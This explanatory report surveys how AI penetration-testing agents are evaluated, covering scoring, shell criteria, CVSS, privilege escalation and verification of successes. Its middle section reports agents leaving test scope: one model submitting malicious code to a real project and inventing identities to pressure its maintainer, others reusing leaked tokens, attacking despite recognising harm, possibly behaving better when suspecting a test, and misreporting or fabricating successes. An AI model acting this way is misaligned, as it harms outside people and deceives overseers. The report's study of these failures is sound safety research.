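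The researchers tested six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and gives them to other agents, each with a prompt written for its task. A separate module tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran two versions, one that used GPT-5 throughout and one that used Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models together as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the delegated work. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

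Each participant's score was the sum over the flaws they found:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(TC_i+W_i)$$

Here W is the severity of the flaw, from 1 point for an informative finding to 8 for a critical one, and TC is its technical complexity. If the participant exploited the flaw, TC is the difficulty of detecting it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If they only confirmed its presence, TC is the difficulty of detection minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploitation. For example, a critical flaw with a difficulty of 3 for both detection and exploitation earns 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if not. Giving more points for flaws that are harder to exploit departs from normal professional practice, in which testers favour easily exploited weaknesses because real intruders will try those first.

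| Rank (of 15) | Participant | Score | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 | 100% |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| 15 | CyAgent (a simpler research agent), GPT-5 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

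The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings and outscored nine of the ten professionals. It led the next person by only 5.2 points, less than a single critical flaw adds for severity, so its second place is not secure. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for proper significance tests. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck at reconnaissance.

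All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access, so a yes-or-no measure of access would have rated them much the same. Yet the best scored more than four times as many points as the worst.

Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, and most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. A client who hires one tester, human or AI, should expect that tester to miss many flaws.

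ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once by running up to eight agents in parallel. One of the best professionals noticed a directory server that deserved a closer look but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS followed up the same kind of lead immediately. Both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old server whose management page would not load in modern browsers because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS worked from a command line and could ignore the outdated encryption.

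ARTEMIS's dependence on the command line was also a weakness. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a web page that displayed its screen. ARTEMIS found two minor flaws in the same page, reported them and moved on. In later trials with different amounts of help, it found the flaw that gave control of the machine in two attempts out of five. The strongest professionals were more likely to keep investigating after a first discovery.

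ARTEMIS also reported flaws that did not exist. Two of the mixed-model version's 11 findings were false, and the GPT-5 version submitted four false findings and a duplicate. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 were valid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had replied with a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone using a browser would have seen. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false findings, but a client's staff would have to spend time investigating them.

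Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and had little more than half its findings accepted. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the researcher who watched every agent, ready to stop it, or the university employee who monitored the network. But the $60 is based on an average salary, and security firms usually charge clients more.

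A cheap agent could still be valuable because it can test more often. Scarfone and colleagues thought one penetration test a year might be enough, largely because of the cost and risk. An agent could test the theatre's server after every update.

The comparison leaves out some difficulties of a real engagement. Most tests last one or two weeks, not ten hours. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally block, so the participants did not have to avoid detection. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

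No participant, human or agent, went out of scope. Lin and colleagues counted any contact with a system outside the listed ranges as a violation, including contact with the university's suppliers, and also watched for unsafe actions such as social engineering. The agents had constant supervision, so their staying in scope is weak evidence about what they would do alone.

### The scope violations of July 2026

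Agents with less supervision and more freedom did much worse in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In each run, the agent had to break through the network and retrieve protected data. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across 10 of the runs.

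| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services and reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

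AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents therefore did not escape from a sealed environment. Their prompt named several systems they were not allowed to attack, but it set no rules for the internet or for social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. That mistake cannot fully explain why agents broke the limits, since they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

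AISI concluded that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It is tightening internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions in real time, on the principle that containment should not depend on an agent behaving well. OpenAI also concluded that test environments must improve as models do. It promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions, many of which are common terms in rules of engagement.

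Anthropic focused more on the model. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its human targets as simulated characters. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that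 the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. An explicit ban worked far better than evidence of harm, but a client could hardly accept a tester who ignores bans that often. A ban might work better still in the original prompt, where testers would normally put it.

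Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues think the exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected its behaviour was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether such suspicion or better training explains the improvement in newer models. This matters to clients because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not do so on a real job. Newer models are also not always more restrained. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

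Sometimes the people running a test get the scope wrong. OpenAI describes a separate exercise run by Irregular, in which the models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models under similar conditions. The old advice to check who owns each target could have prevented the mix-up over the name. The models had much less reason to suspect a mistake than Mythos 5 did, but a careful tester who noticed signs of a real business would have stopped to ask.

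### Does scope belong in the definition?

The working definition does not require an agent to stay in scope. A measure of capability does not need that requirement, because criminals are not bound by a scope. Suppose an agent could get into the theatre's server only by first breaking into the company that supplies the ticket application. Counting that as a failure would give a low score to an agent that had done something harder and more dangerous than a direct attack.

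A test is still meaningful even if the agent can attack other machines. The definition requires a shell on the named server, so breaking into a stranger's machine does not count by itself. Whether the agent disobeyed an instruction along the way also does not affect a capability score.

Someone who claims that an agent can replace a professional tester can't ignore scope in this way. The theatre cannot give a tester permission to attack its supplier. In AISI's test, the overall rate of attacks on outsiders was 8%, and a security firm whose staff did this in 8% of their jobs would soon lose its clients. The test used a hard task with the usual filters off, so a commercial product might do much better.

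We also don't have a good estimate of how often people break the rules. AISI did not have professionals attempt the same task, and the ten in the ARTEMIS study are too few to give a reliable rate. If professionals broke the rules in 8% of jobs, a group of ten would still have a better than 40% chance of showing no violations. The clearer difference for now is that a professional has agreed to the rules and can be held accountable for breaking them, whereas responsibility for an agent's violations falls on whoever ran it.

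Researchers could report how often agents leave the scope of a test alongside how often they gain access. Järviniemi and colleagues have built 100 simulated scenarios that measure whether a model attacks outsiders during a security exercise. A vendor who offers an agent as a substitute for a human tester should publish how often the agent leaves the scope, how many false findings it reports, and how much supervision it had.

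## Why a shell and code execution are the outcomes that count

An agent in the 300-server test succeeded only if it obtained a shell, although a professional tester can do a good job without breaking in. There are good reasons for that criterion, but a shell often gives an intruder less than the "full control" in the working definition, and many serious crimes do not require one.

### From one flaw to many kinds of harm

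Most flaws let an attacker do one particular thing. One flaw in the theatre's ticket application might expose customers' orders, and another might let an attacker crash the application. Code execution lets the attacker choose what to do after getting in. An intruder who runs code through the file-upload flaw could copy the orders, change the ticket prices or halt sales, if the account running the application has permission.

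These actions each harm a different property that security professionals try to protect. Copying the orders violates confidentiality, because someone reads data they should not see. Changing the prices violates integrity, and halting sales violates availability. Code execution can threaten all three properties at once.

A shell also gives the intruder a base for further attacks. Luo and colleagues suggest that an agent could install attack tools, or a small version of its own decision-making software, on each machine it takes over. It could then spread through a network like a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Their experiment does not test this, because each run ends at the first shell.

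A shell is also easy to check. Researchers can run a harmless command through it and look at the output, whereas it may take an expert to judge whether a written report describes a real flaw.

### How CVSS rates such flaws

The usual standard for rating the severity of a flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. *Prioritizing patching*, an explainer from the security company Sophos, lists the metrics in the current version, 4.0. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit, for example whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need an account. Six describe the impact by rating the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected as a result.

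The impact ratings in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* reflect "the direct consequence of a successful exploit", but none of them measures whether the attacker can run code. A flaw that allows code execution therefore scores highly only because of what the attacker can do by running code.

The vulnerable system is typically a single piece of software, such as an application or an operating system. If it is the theatre's ticket application, the database and the operating system count as subsequent systems. The file-upload flaw would probably get three high ratings for the application. The three ratings for the subsequent systems depend partly on which account runs the application. All three would be high with an administrator account. With a limited account, the confidentiality rating might still be high, because the application's files contain the database password, but the intruder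 could do less damage to the operating system.

Older versions of CVSS had one metric, called scope, for whether damage could spread beyond the vulnerable system. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* replaces it with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. This makes it easier to describe a break-in that ruins one application but leaves the rest of the server unharmed.

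An SQL injection flaw that exposes every customer record would also get a high rating for confidentiality, even if it didn't allow code execution. CVSS therefore supports treating code execution as a severe outcome, but not as the only one.

### What each end point proves

Researchers could stop an agent's run at several other points. The table compares six of them on the theatre's server.

| End point | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
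|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | A written claim that the ticket application runs uploaded files | The agent suspects a flaw | Whether the flaw exists and whether the agent can exploit it |
| Flag | A secret text from a file or database table | The agent can read the place where someone hid the text | What else it can read or change |
| Stolen data | A copy of the customers' addresses | The agent can breach confidentiality | Whether it can change data or run code |
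| Shell | A command that runs under the ticket application's account | The agent can run code with that account's rights | How much the account controls |
| Administrator rights | A change that only an administrator can make | The agent controls the machine | Whether its access will last |
| Lasting access | A way back in after the theatre restarts the server and updates the application | The access no longer depends on the original flaw | What rights the agent will have when it returns |

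A report alone is weak evidence, because agents often claim successes they have not had.

The later rows do not always include the earlier ones. An agent can steal data without a shell, and an intruder with a limited account may find a way to return without becoming administrator. Lasting access matters a great deal to a real intruder, because otherwise the theatre might shut them out by accident when it restarts the server. The 300-server test cannot measure lasting access, because the researchers delete each server after the attempt.

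### The dispute over flags

Luo and colleagues object that flags are unrealistic and that capturing one does not show how much the attack affected the target. Mai and colleagues had made the second objection in 2025. It also applies to the 2026 test, which counts any shell as a success, whether the shell controls the whole server or almost nothing.

Other researchers prefer to count captured flags. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) tested their system of the same name on the 104 web-attack exercises of the XBOW benchmark. Each exercise hides a flag that an agent can reach only by completing the exploit, and an agent that finds the flaw but doesn't retrieve the flag gets no credit. Jaswal and Baghel argue that this rule ensures that every success is an attack someone could carry out in practice.

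Flags also let researchers use one rule for very different flaws. The XBOW exercises cover 26 categories of flaws, many of which do not lead to a shell. If success required a shell, the researchers would have to leave out those exercises or count every attempt at them as a failure.

In AWE, a language model reads reconnaissance results and chooses among specialised modules, each written for one kind of flaw. The module for cross-site scripting sends harmless markers to find where the site repeats a visitor's input and which characters it filters. The model uses this information to write an attack, and a browser checks whether the attack runs. These hand-written routines would break the working definition's ban on guidance, but they make AWE fast. It averaged 53 seconds per exercise, compared with 191 for MAPTA, a more general system.

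The table shows how many exercises each system solved. AWE ran Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA ran GPT-5.

| Kind of flaw | Exercises | AWE | MAPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| SQL injection, including blind | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Template injection | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| Command injection | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| All exercises | 104 | 54 | 80 |

Command injection makes a server run the attacker's commands. Template injection makes it treat a visitor's input as part of a page template, which often leads to code execution. AWE solved 12 of the 24 exercises on these two flaws and MAPTA solved 20, assuming no exercise involves both. AWE did much better than MAPTA on cross-site scripting, where the attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. A flag total combines these different skills, so it is a poor estimate of how often a system could take over a server. Jaswal and Baghel also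 report results for each kind of flaw, which are more useful for that purpose.

The value of a flag as evidence also depends on where the researchers hide it. In one AutoPenBench exercise that Gioacchini and colleagues describe, the agent has to log in to a student's account, become administrator and read a flag in the administrator's own folder. Reading that flag proves more than getting a shell would. Reading a flag in a database table might prove only that the agent could read the table. It may be best to keep using flags but state what rights an agent needs to read each one.

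### Two shells on the theatre's server

The working definition treats a shell, arbitrary code execution and full control as if gaining one meant gaining all three. Luo and colleagues even describe running a trivial command on the target as confirmation of full compromise. The table compares what an intruder who obtains a shell through the ticket application could do next if the application runs under a limited account or as administrator.

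| Action | Limited account | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer records | Yes, using the database password in the application's files | Yes |
| Change ticket prices | Yes, if the application's database login allows it | Yes |
| Halt ticket sales | Yes, by stopping the application | Yes |
| Read other files on the server | Only files that this account may open | Yes |
| Shut down the database program | No | Yes |
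| Create user accounts | No | Yes |
| Switch off the server's logging | No | Yes |

The limited account does not give the intruder full control, but it allows the three actions that would hurt the theatre most. Mainly, the intruder cannot hide or use the rest of the machine.

A more careful administrator could make the same shell almost useless. The theatre might run the application in a container, make its files read-only, and give it a database login that can add new orders but not read old ones. An intruder could still interfere with new sales but could not copy the customer records. Under a shell criterion, this break-in would count the same as one that gave the intruder control of the whole server.

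Even an administrator inside a container controls only that container, and must exploit another weakness or a careless setting to control the computer running the container. Each target in the 300-server test is a container, so an agent that took complete control of one would still not control the researchers' computer.

The earlier benchmark by Mai and colleagues shows that the gap between getting a shell and getting administrator rights is often large. TermiAgent made up to five attempts at each of the 230 servers.

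| Model | Servers with a shell | Servers with administrator rights | Share of shells with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 46 | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 118 | 56 | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 60 | 46% |

DeepSeek-V3 obtained a shell on 37 more servers than GPT-5, but had administrator rights on six fewer. Which model did better therefore depends on whether we count all shells or only those with administrator rights. The benchmark did not assess privilege escalation, so the number of administrator shells probably depends mostly on which programs the agent broke into and how the researchers had set them up. That number is weak evidence of whether an agent with a limited account could gain more rights.

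### Measuring privilege escalation

An agent can gain administrator rights either directly from the first exploit or by starting with a limited shell and escalating. The overall probability is

$$P(A)=P(S_A)+P(S_L)\,P(E\mid S_L)$$

Here A means that the agent ends up with administrator rights, S_A that its first shell already has them, S_L that its first shell is limited, and E that it then escalates. With Qwen3-30B, for example, TermiAgent had administrator rights on 56 of the 230 servers and a limited shell on another 62. If it could escalate on half of those 62, it would have administrator rights on 87 servers. The 300-server test estimates only the chance of getting either kind of shell, so estimating the probability of escalation requires a separate test.

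Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, built such a test from 12 Linux machines. On each machine, the agent starts with a login to a limited account, and one weakness leads to administrator rights. On one machine, the administrator's password is in a text file in the user's folder. On another, a script that the limited account can edit runs regularly with administrator rights. The weaknesses are configuration mistakes, which human testers usually look for by hand. The researchers left out flaws in the operating system's core, partly because exploits for them can make a machine unstable.

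The agent could either run a command or try a username and password. It usually had 60 rounds to become administrator. In some runs, the researchers hinted at the kind of weakness, such as a password that might be in the filesystem. They also gave the machines to a professional tester with seven years of experience, who had about five minutes for each one and could use the internet.

| Attacker | Solved without hints (of 12) | Solved with hints (of 12) |
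|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a record of its commands | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with summarised notes | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B, with a record of its commands | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a record of its commands | 2 | 6 |
| Best older automatic tool | 2 | Not tested |

Summarised notes doubled GPT-4-Turbo's score when it had no hints. The notes listed possible lines of attack as well as facts, which may have helped it plan. None of the attackers solved a machine with a vulnerable backup job, even with a hint. To exploit the job, the attacker has to prepare files and then wait for the server to run the backup.

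These results are a rough guide at best, because the comparison with people rests on one tester, who solved one machine by recognising a password from an earlier machine. The results are also out of date. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models ten times on each of the 12 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 became administrator within 20 rounds in all 120 runs, including the ten on the backup job.

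A much smaller model came close. Normann and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3 that has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a single consumer graphics card. It became administrator within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs. They trained it first on successful attacks by a larger model and then by trial and error, with a reward for becoming administrator, which raised its success rate to 93.3%. The final training cost about $121, and each successful escalation then cost about a fifth of a cent.

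The researchers kept the benchmark's passwords, file locations and other details out of the training data, so the model did not simply memorise the answers. But it was trained on every kind of weakness in the benchmark except one, which the researchers deliberately left out, and all eight of its failures were on that kind. In these tasks, the limited account is allowed to start containers. The model usually became administrator inside a new container but could not extend those rights to the server itself. If administrator rights anywhere had counted as success, many of these failures would have passed. The researchers avoided this by requiring the agent to read a secret file that only the server's administrator could open.

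Success has different meanings even on these 12 cases. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), an agent succeeds if it obtains an administrator shell or correctly identifies the administrator's password. The two are often equivalent in practice, but a password is useless if the server does not accept it for login. The study excludes the initial break-in, so it starts roughly where the 300-server test ends.

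Claude's 100% should not go into the formula as the chance of escalation on an ordinary server, because each test machine has a known weakness and a well-maintained server may have none. The agent would then need something harder, such as a flaw in the core of the operating system. Still, the 2026 results weaken the idea that a limited account is a reliable safety barrier. The best models can be expected to find a common configuration mistake, and a small model with suitable training can often find one too.

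### Serious harm without a shell

A criterion that requires code execution can also make an attack look less serious than it is. SQL injection could expose every customer's address, and a simpler flaw might let anyone read a stranger's order by changing the order number in a URL. The customers would lose as much privacy as if the thief had used a shell.

Fraud may not require unusual input. Suppose the ticket application calculates refunds from a price that the customer's browser sends. Someone could buy a £10 ticket, change the price to £1,000 and ask for a refund. The server would run only the code its developers wrote, but the refund rules would be wrong. A thief who learned the manager's password could commit a similar fraud by logging in to the theatre's payment provider, without touching the theatre's server.

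Tests that use flags can include such attacks, but AWE was not designed to find them. Jaswal and Baghel excluded flaws in business rules because an agent needs to understand the business to recognise them. MAPTA did better than AWE on exercises with these flaws, which suggests that general-purpose agents can find some of them. MAPTA would get no credit for finding them under a shell criterion.

Luo and colleagues count only full compromise as autonomous penetration because they consider it the most severe outcome. That ranking is reasonable for attacks on the same machine, since an intruder with full control can usually also steal its data. But it does not hold across different machines, because a shell on an empty test server is much less harmful than the theft of a hospital's patient records.

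A shell criterion is therefore a good measure of whether an agent can turn a remote flaw into code execution, but not of how much harm it can do. An agent can succeed by getting a shell that gives it almost nothing, and may fail even if it steals every customer record. A low shell rate is also weak evidence that an agent is safe, because the agent might still be good at stealing data or committing fraud.

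Researchers who use a shell as the end point should report what privileges it gave the agent and test separately whether the agent can gain more. They should also count data theft and fraud as separate outcomes. CVE-Bench already does something similar with its eight goals.

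## How successes are verified and counted

After choosing an outcome to measure, such as getting a shell, researchers must check that the agent achieved it and combine the results of many runs into one score. Both steps can change the score a great deal. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 69.3% in the 300-server test could mean that it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its runs or in more than two thirds.

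### Evidence from the target

The best evidence of a break-in comes directly from the target rather than from the agent's account. On the theatre's server, researchers could look for a live shell connection and send a harmless command through it to confirm which machine answers. They could also hide a random string in a file and ask the agent for it. If only an administrator can open that file, a correct answer also proves administrator access.

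Luo and colleagues check for a live connection. A secret text is easier to check after the run, but researchers should generate a new one each time because a model may have memorized a published one.

*Ulysses* (2026) describes a system that keeps the agent away from the checking software by running the agent on one computer and the target and checker on another. Two programs beside the checker listen for signs of code execution or stolen data. The agent cannot contact them directly, so it cannot fake a signal. The checker confirms a success only when the agent submits the correct random flag.

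### Why the agent's report is not enough

*ATOBench* (2026) points out that the same agent chooses which tests to run and decides what the results prove. A mistake in its reasoning can therefore carry over into its report. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, agents reported almost twice as many successes as the researchers could confirm. The researchers recommend checking the evidence separately and telling the agent when a claim fails so that it can keep working.

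False claims are common even when the goal is a simple flag. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general programming agents on 22 of the XBOW web exercises. Eight of the 13 systems produced a false flag at least once, often by mistaking encoded text for the real flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not solve the problem.

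One of these systems, SickHackShark, uploaded a test file containing text in the format of a flag. When the website displayed the text, the agent mistook it for the real flag and stopped. Relying on the agent's report would have meant counting a false success. The agent had already combined the two flaws needed for the attack, so it might well have succeeded if it had continued.

A model can also invent evidence of success. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an action and its supposed result in a single reply, without running anything. This happened in up to 38.4% of its runs on one set of capture-the-flag tasks. Sometimes the invented result contained a real flag, probably from the training data, and a checker that only compares flags would count such a run as a break-in.

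*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) proposes tracing where each flag came from. A flag counts as a genuine solution if the target revealed it after the agent exploited a flaw, but not if it appears only in the model's reasoning. Two language models from different companies label the steps, which should reduce the risk that a judge favours its own family of models.

Reports can also leave out real results. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people using language models in penetration tests, found reports that overstated an attack or named the wrong machine. It also found omissions: when two participants asked the model to look back through its records, the model found results it had left out. Researchers who check only the successes an agent claims would miss such results.

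### Proof on three public machines

*Big Enough to Break Out*, a September 2026 study from the University of Virginia, tested agents on three public practice machines (Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll). Depending on the machine, an agent had to prove success with verified administrator access, the contents of a named file or direct evidence of code execution. The model's own claim was never sufficient. In the newer of the two systems tested, the software accepted an observation only if it was an exact excerpt from real tool output.

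For Bob and Tr0ll, the researchers also wrote 14-step checklists before reading the records of the runs. They based each checklist on at least two published solutions but accepted other valid routes. The table leaves out results with an extra memory feature, which did not improve the outcomes.

| System | Target | Successful runs | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older PentestGPT, Kimi K2.5 | Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | No checklist |
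| Older PentestGPT, Kimi K2.5 | Bob | 0 of 1 | 7 of 14 |
| Older PentestGPT, Kimi K2.5 | Tr0ll | 0 of 2 | 9 and 7 of 14 |
| Newer PentestGPT, Claude Opus 4.8 | Metasploitable 2 | 3 of 3 | No checklist |
| Newer PentestGPT, Claude Opus 4.8 | Bob | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 each time |
| Newer PentestGPT, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tr0ll | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 each time |

There is good evidence that these break-ins happened, but the success rates are very uncertain. The study has between one and five runs per condition and draws no statistical conclusions. A system that succeeds half the time would succeed in three out of three runs one time in eight. All three machines have public walkthroughs, which may have been in the models' training data.

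The researchers excluded runs in which the target malfunctioned, the software crashed, the model's provider refused the request, or the agent hit a limit on turns or decisions while still making progress. These rules make sense in a study of how well agents reason, but an attacker would have to deal with refusals and crashes. In the 300-server test, by contrast, running out of time counts as a failure.

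The three machines are also fairly short exercises. The researchers tried the newer system, now running Claude Opus 5, on a longer one called Enigma. In three exploratory runs, it used up its 60 decisions without obtaining a shell. Two of the final records contained no exploit attempts.

### Credit for partial progress

A yes-or-no score is the same for an agent that fails at the last step and one that never finds an open port. Peng and colleagues argue in their review of earlier tests that these failures reveal very different abilities. Some researchers therefore count milestones, such as identifying a service, finding a password or obtaining a first shell. AutoPenBench converts these milestones into a progress rate between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University use eleven milestones and judge by hand which ones each run has reached.

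Suppose the milestones on the theatre's server are finding the open ports, identifying the ticket application, identifying its version, finding the flaw, running code and obtaining a shell. An agent that reaches only the first four scores 67% without penetrating the server. Another agent could also average 67% over three servers by taking over two and reaching no milestones on the third.

The steps also differ in difficulty. In one exercise, Peng and colleagues had agents attack a version of the Apache web server with a publicly known flaw. Agents identified the correct flaw in 25 of 30 runs but exploited it in only eight. A milestone score would still give the other 17 runs credit for identifying the flaw.

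The number of steps completed can be a misleading measure of how far a system got into a machine, as the older system's failures on Bob and Tr0ll show. On Bob, it completed seven steps and could run commands through a limited account, but it never became administrator. In its better run on Tr0ll, it completed nine steps but was still guessing passwords when it stalled, so it had got further into Bob despite the lower total. The Bob run would have met the shell criterion of the 300-server test, but it was not autonomous because a person typed the commands.

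A checklist may also undervalue an unexpected route. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes its milestones from published solutions to exercises that each have one intended path, so an agent that found a shortcut could complete the task but miss several milestones.

Milestones are still useful for finding where agents get stuck, and developers can use them to see early that a model is close to succeeding. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that only four of the benchmarks it covers give partial credit and that completion rate remains the usual headline figure. Completion rate is the right headline figure for autonomous penetration because partial progress does not give an attacker control of anything.

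### The best of three runs

The best-of-three rule in the 300-server test is a version of pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's best result was 104 of the 150 Tier 1 servers. The illustrative calculations below are based on that number and do not come from Luo and colleagues.

The model made 450 runs against these servers. If it succeeded exactly once on each of the 104 servers, it succeeded in 104 runs, or 23.1%. If it succeeded all three times on each, it succeeded in 312 runs, or 69.3%. The best-of-three score would be the same in either case.

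We can narrow this range with some assumptions. Suppose every server is equally hard, each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of failing three times is (1 − p)³, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^3$$

Setting P to 104/150 gives p ≈ 0.33. Under these assumptions, a model that fails in about two thirds of its runs would still score 69.3%.

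The servers are not equally hard, though. The five whose flaw has no Metasploit exploit, for example, were probably out of reach. If difficulty varies but the runs are still independent, the average success rate per run must be higher than 33% to produce the same score, because repeated successes on an easy server add nothing to a best-of-three count. The true rate is therefore probably between about 33% and 69%, and 23.1% is possible but unlikely.

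The formula can fail badly when some targets are much harder than others. For example, Kimi-K2.5's success rate without a description was 18.3% in a single attempt. The formula would predict about 96% over 16 attempts, but Fan and colleagues measured only 20%.

If an attacker can retry unnoticed, the relevant rate is the chance of getting in at least once over several attempts. If the theatre's administrator would notice a failed attack and block the attacker, the success rate for a single run matters more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives successes out of ten attempts, so readers can work out either rate. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, a difference that would be lost if the results showed only whether each model succeeded at least once.

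### How precise is 69.3%?

A different set of similar servers would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method is the Wilson interval, which also reproduces the intervals that Luo and colleagues give for two other models:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

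Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.693), z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and n is the number of independent cases. Choosing n is difficult because the 150 servers share only 30 vulnerabilities. Two more illustrative calculations show how much the choice matters.

| Assumption | Independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every server is a separate case | 150 | 61.5% to 76.2% |
| Servers with the same flaw always give the same result | 30 | 51.4% to 82.8% |

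The truth is probably somewhere in between. AISI handles a similar problem by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, and of runs within those tasks, to see how much the estimate changes. Researchers could do the same here by drawing whole vulnerabilities, each with all five of its servers, instead of single servers.

Under either assumption, Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, which got into 102 servers, is too small to show which model is better. Gemini is clearly ahead of Qwen2.5-72B, which had a 12.0% success rate. Even with only 30 independent cases, the upper end of the interval for Qwen's rate would be about 28%.

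These intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases. No formula can convert a success rate on 30 selected flaws into a success rate against servers on the internet.

### Time, steps and tokens

An agent that fails may simply have run out of time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change when agents can use more tokens. They gave each agent a very large budget and recorded when it first succeeded. From those records, they could calculate the success rate at any smaller budget t:

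$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

N is the number of runs, s is 1 if a run eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise, and κ is the number of tokens the run had used when it succeeded. The term in bold is 1 if the run succeeded within the budget and 0 otherwise.

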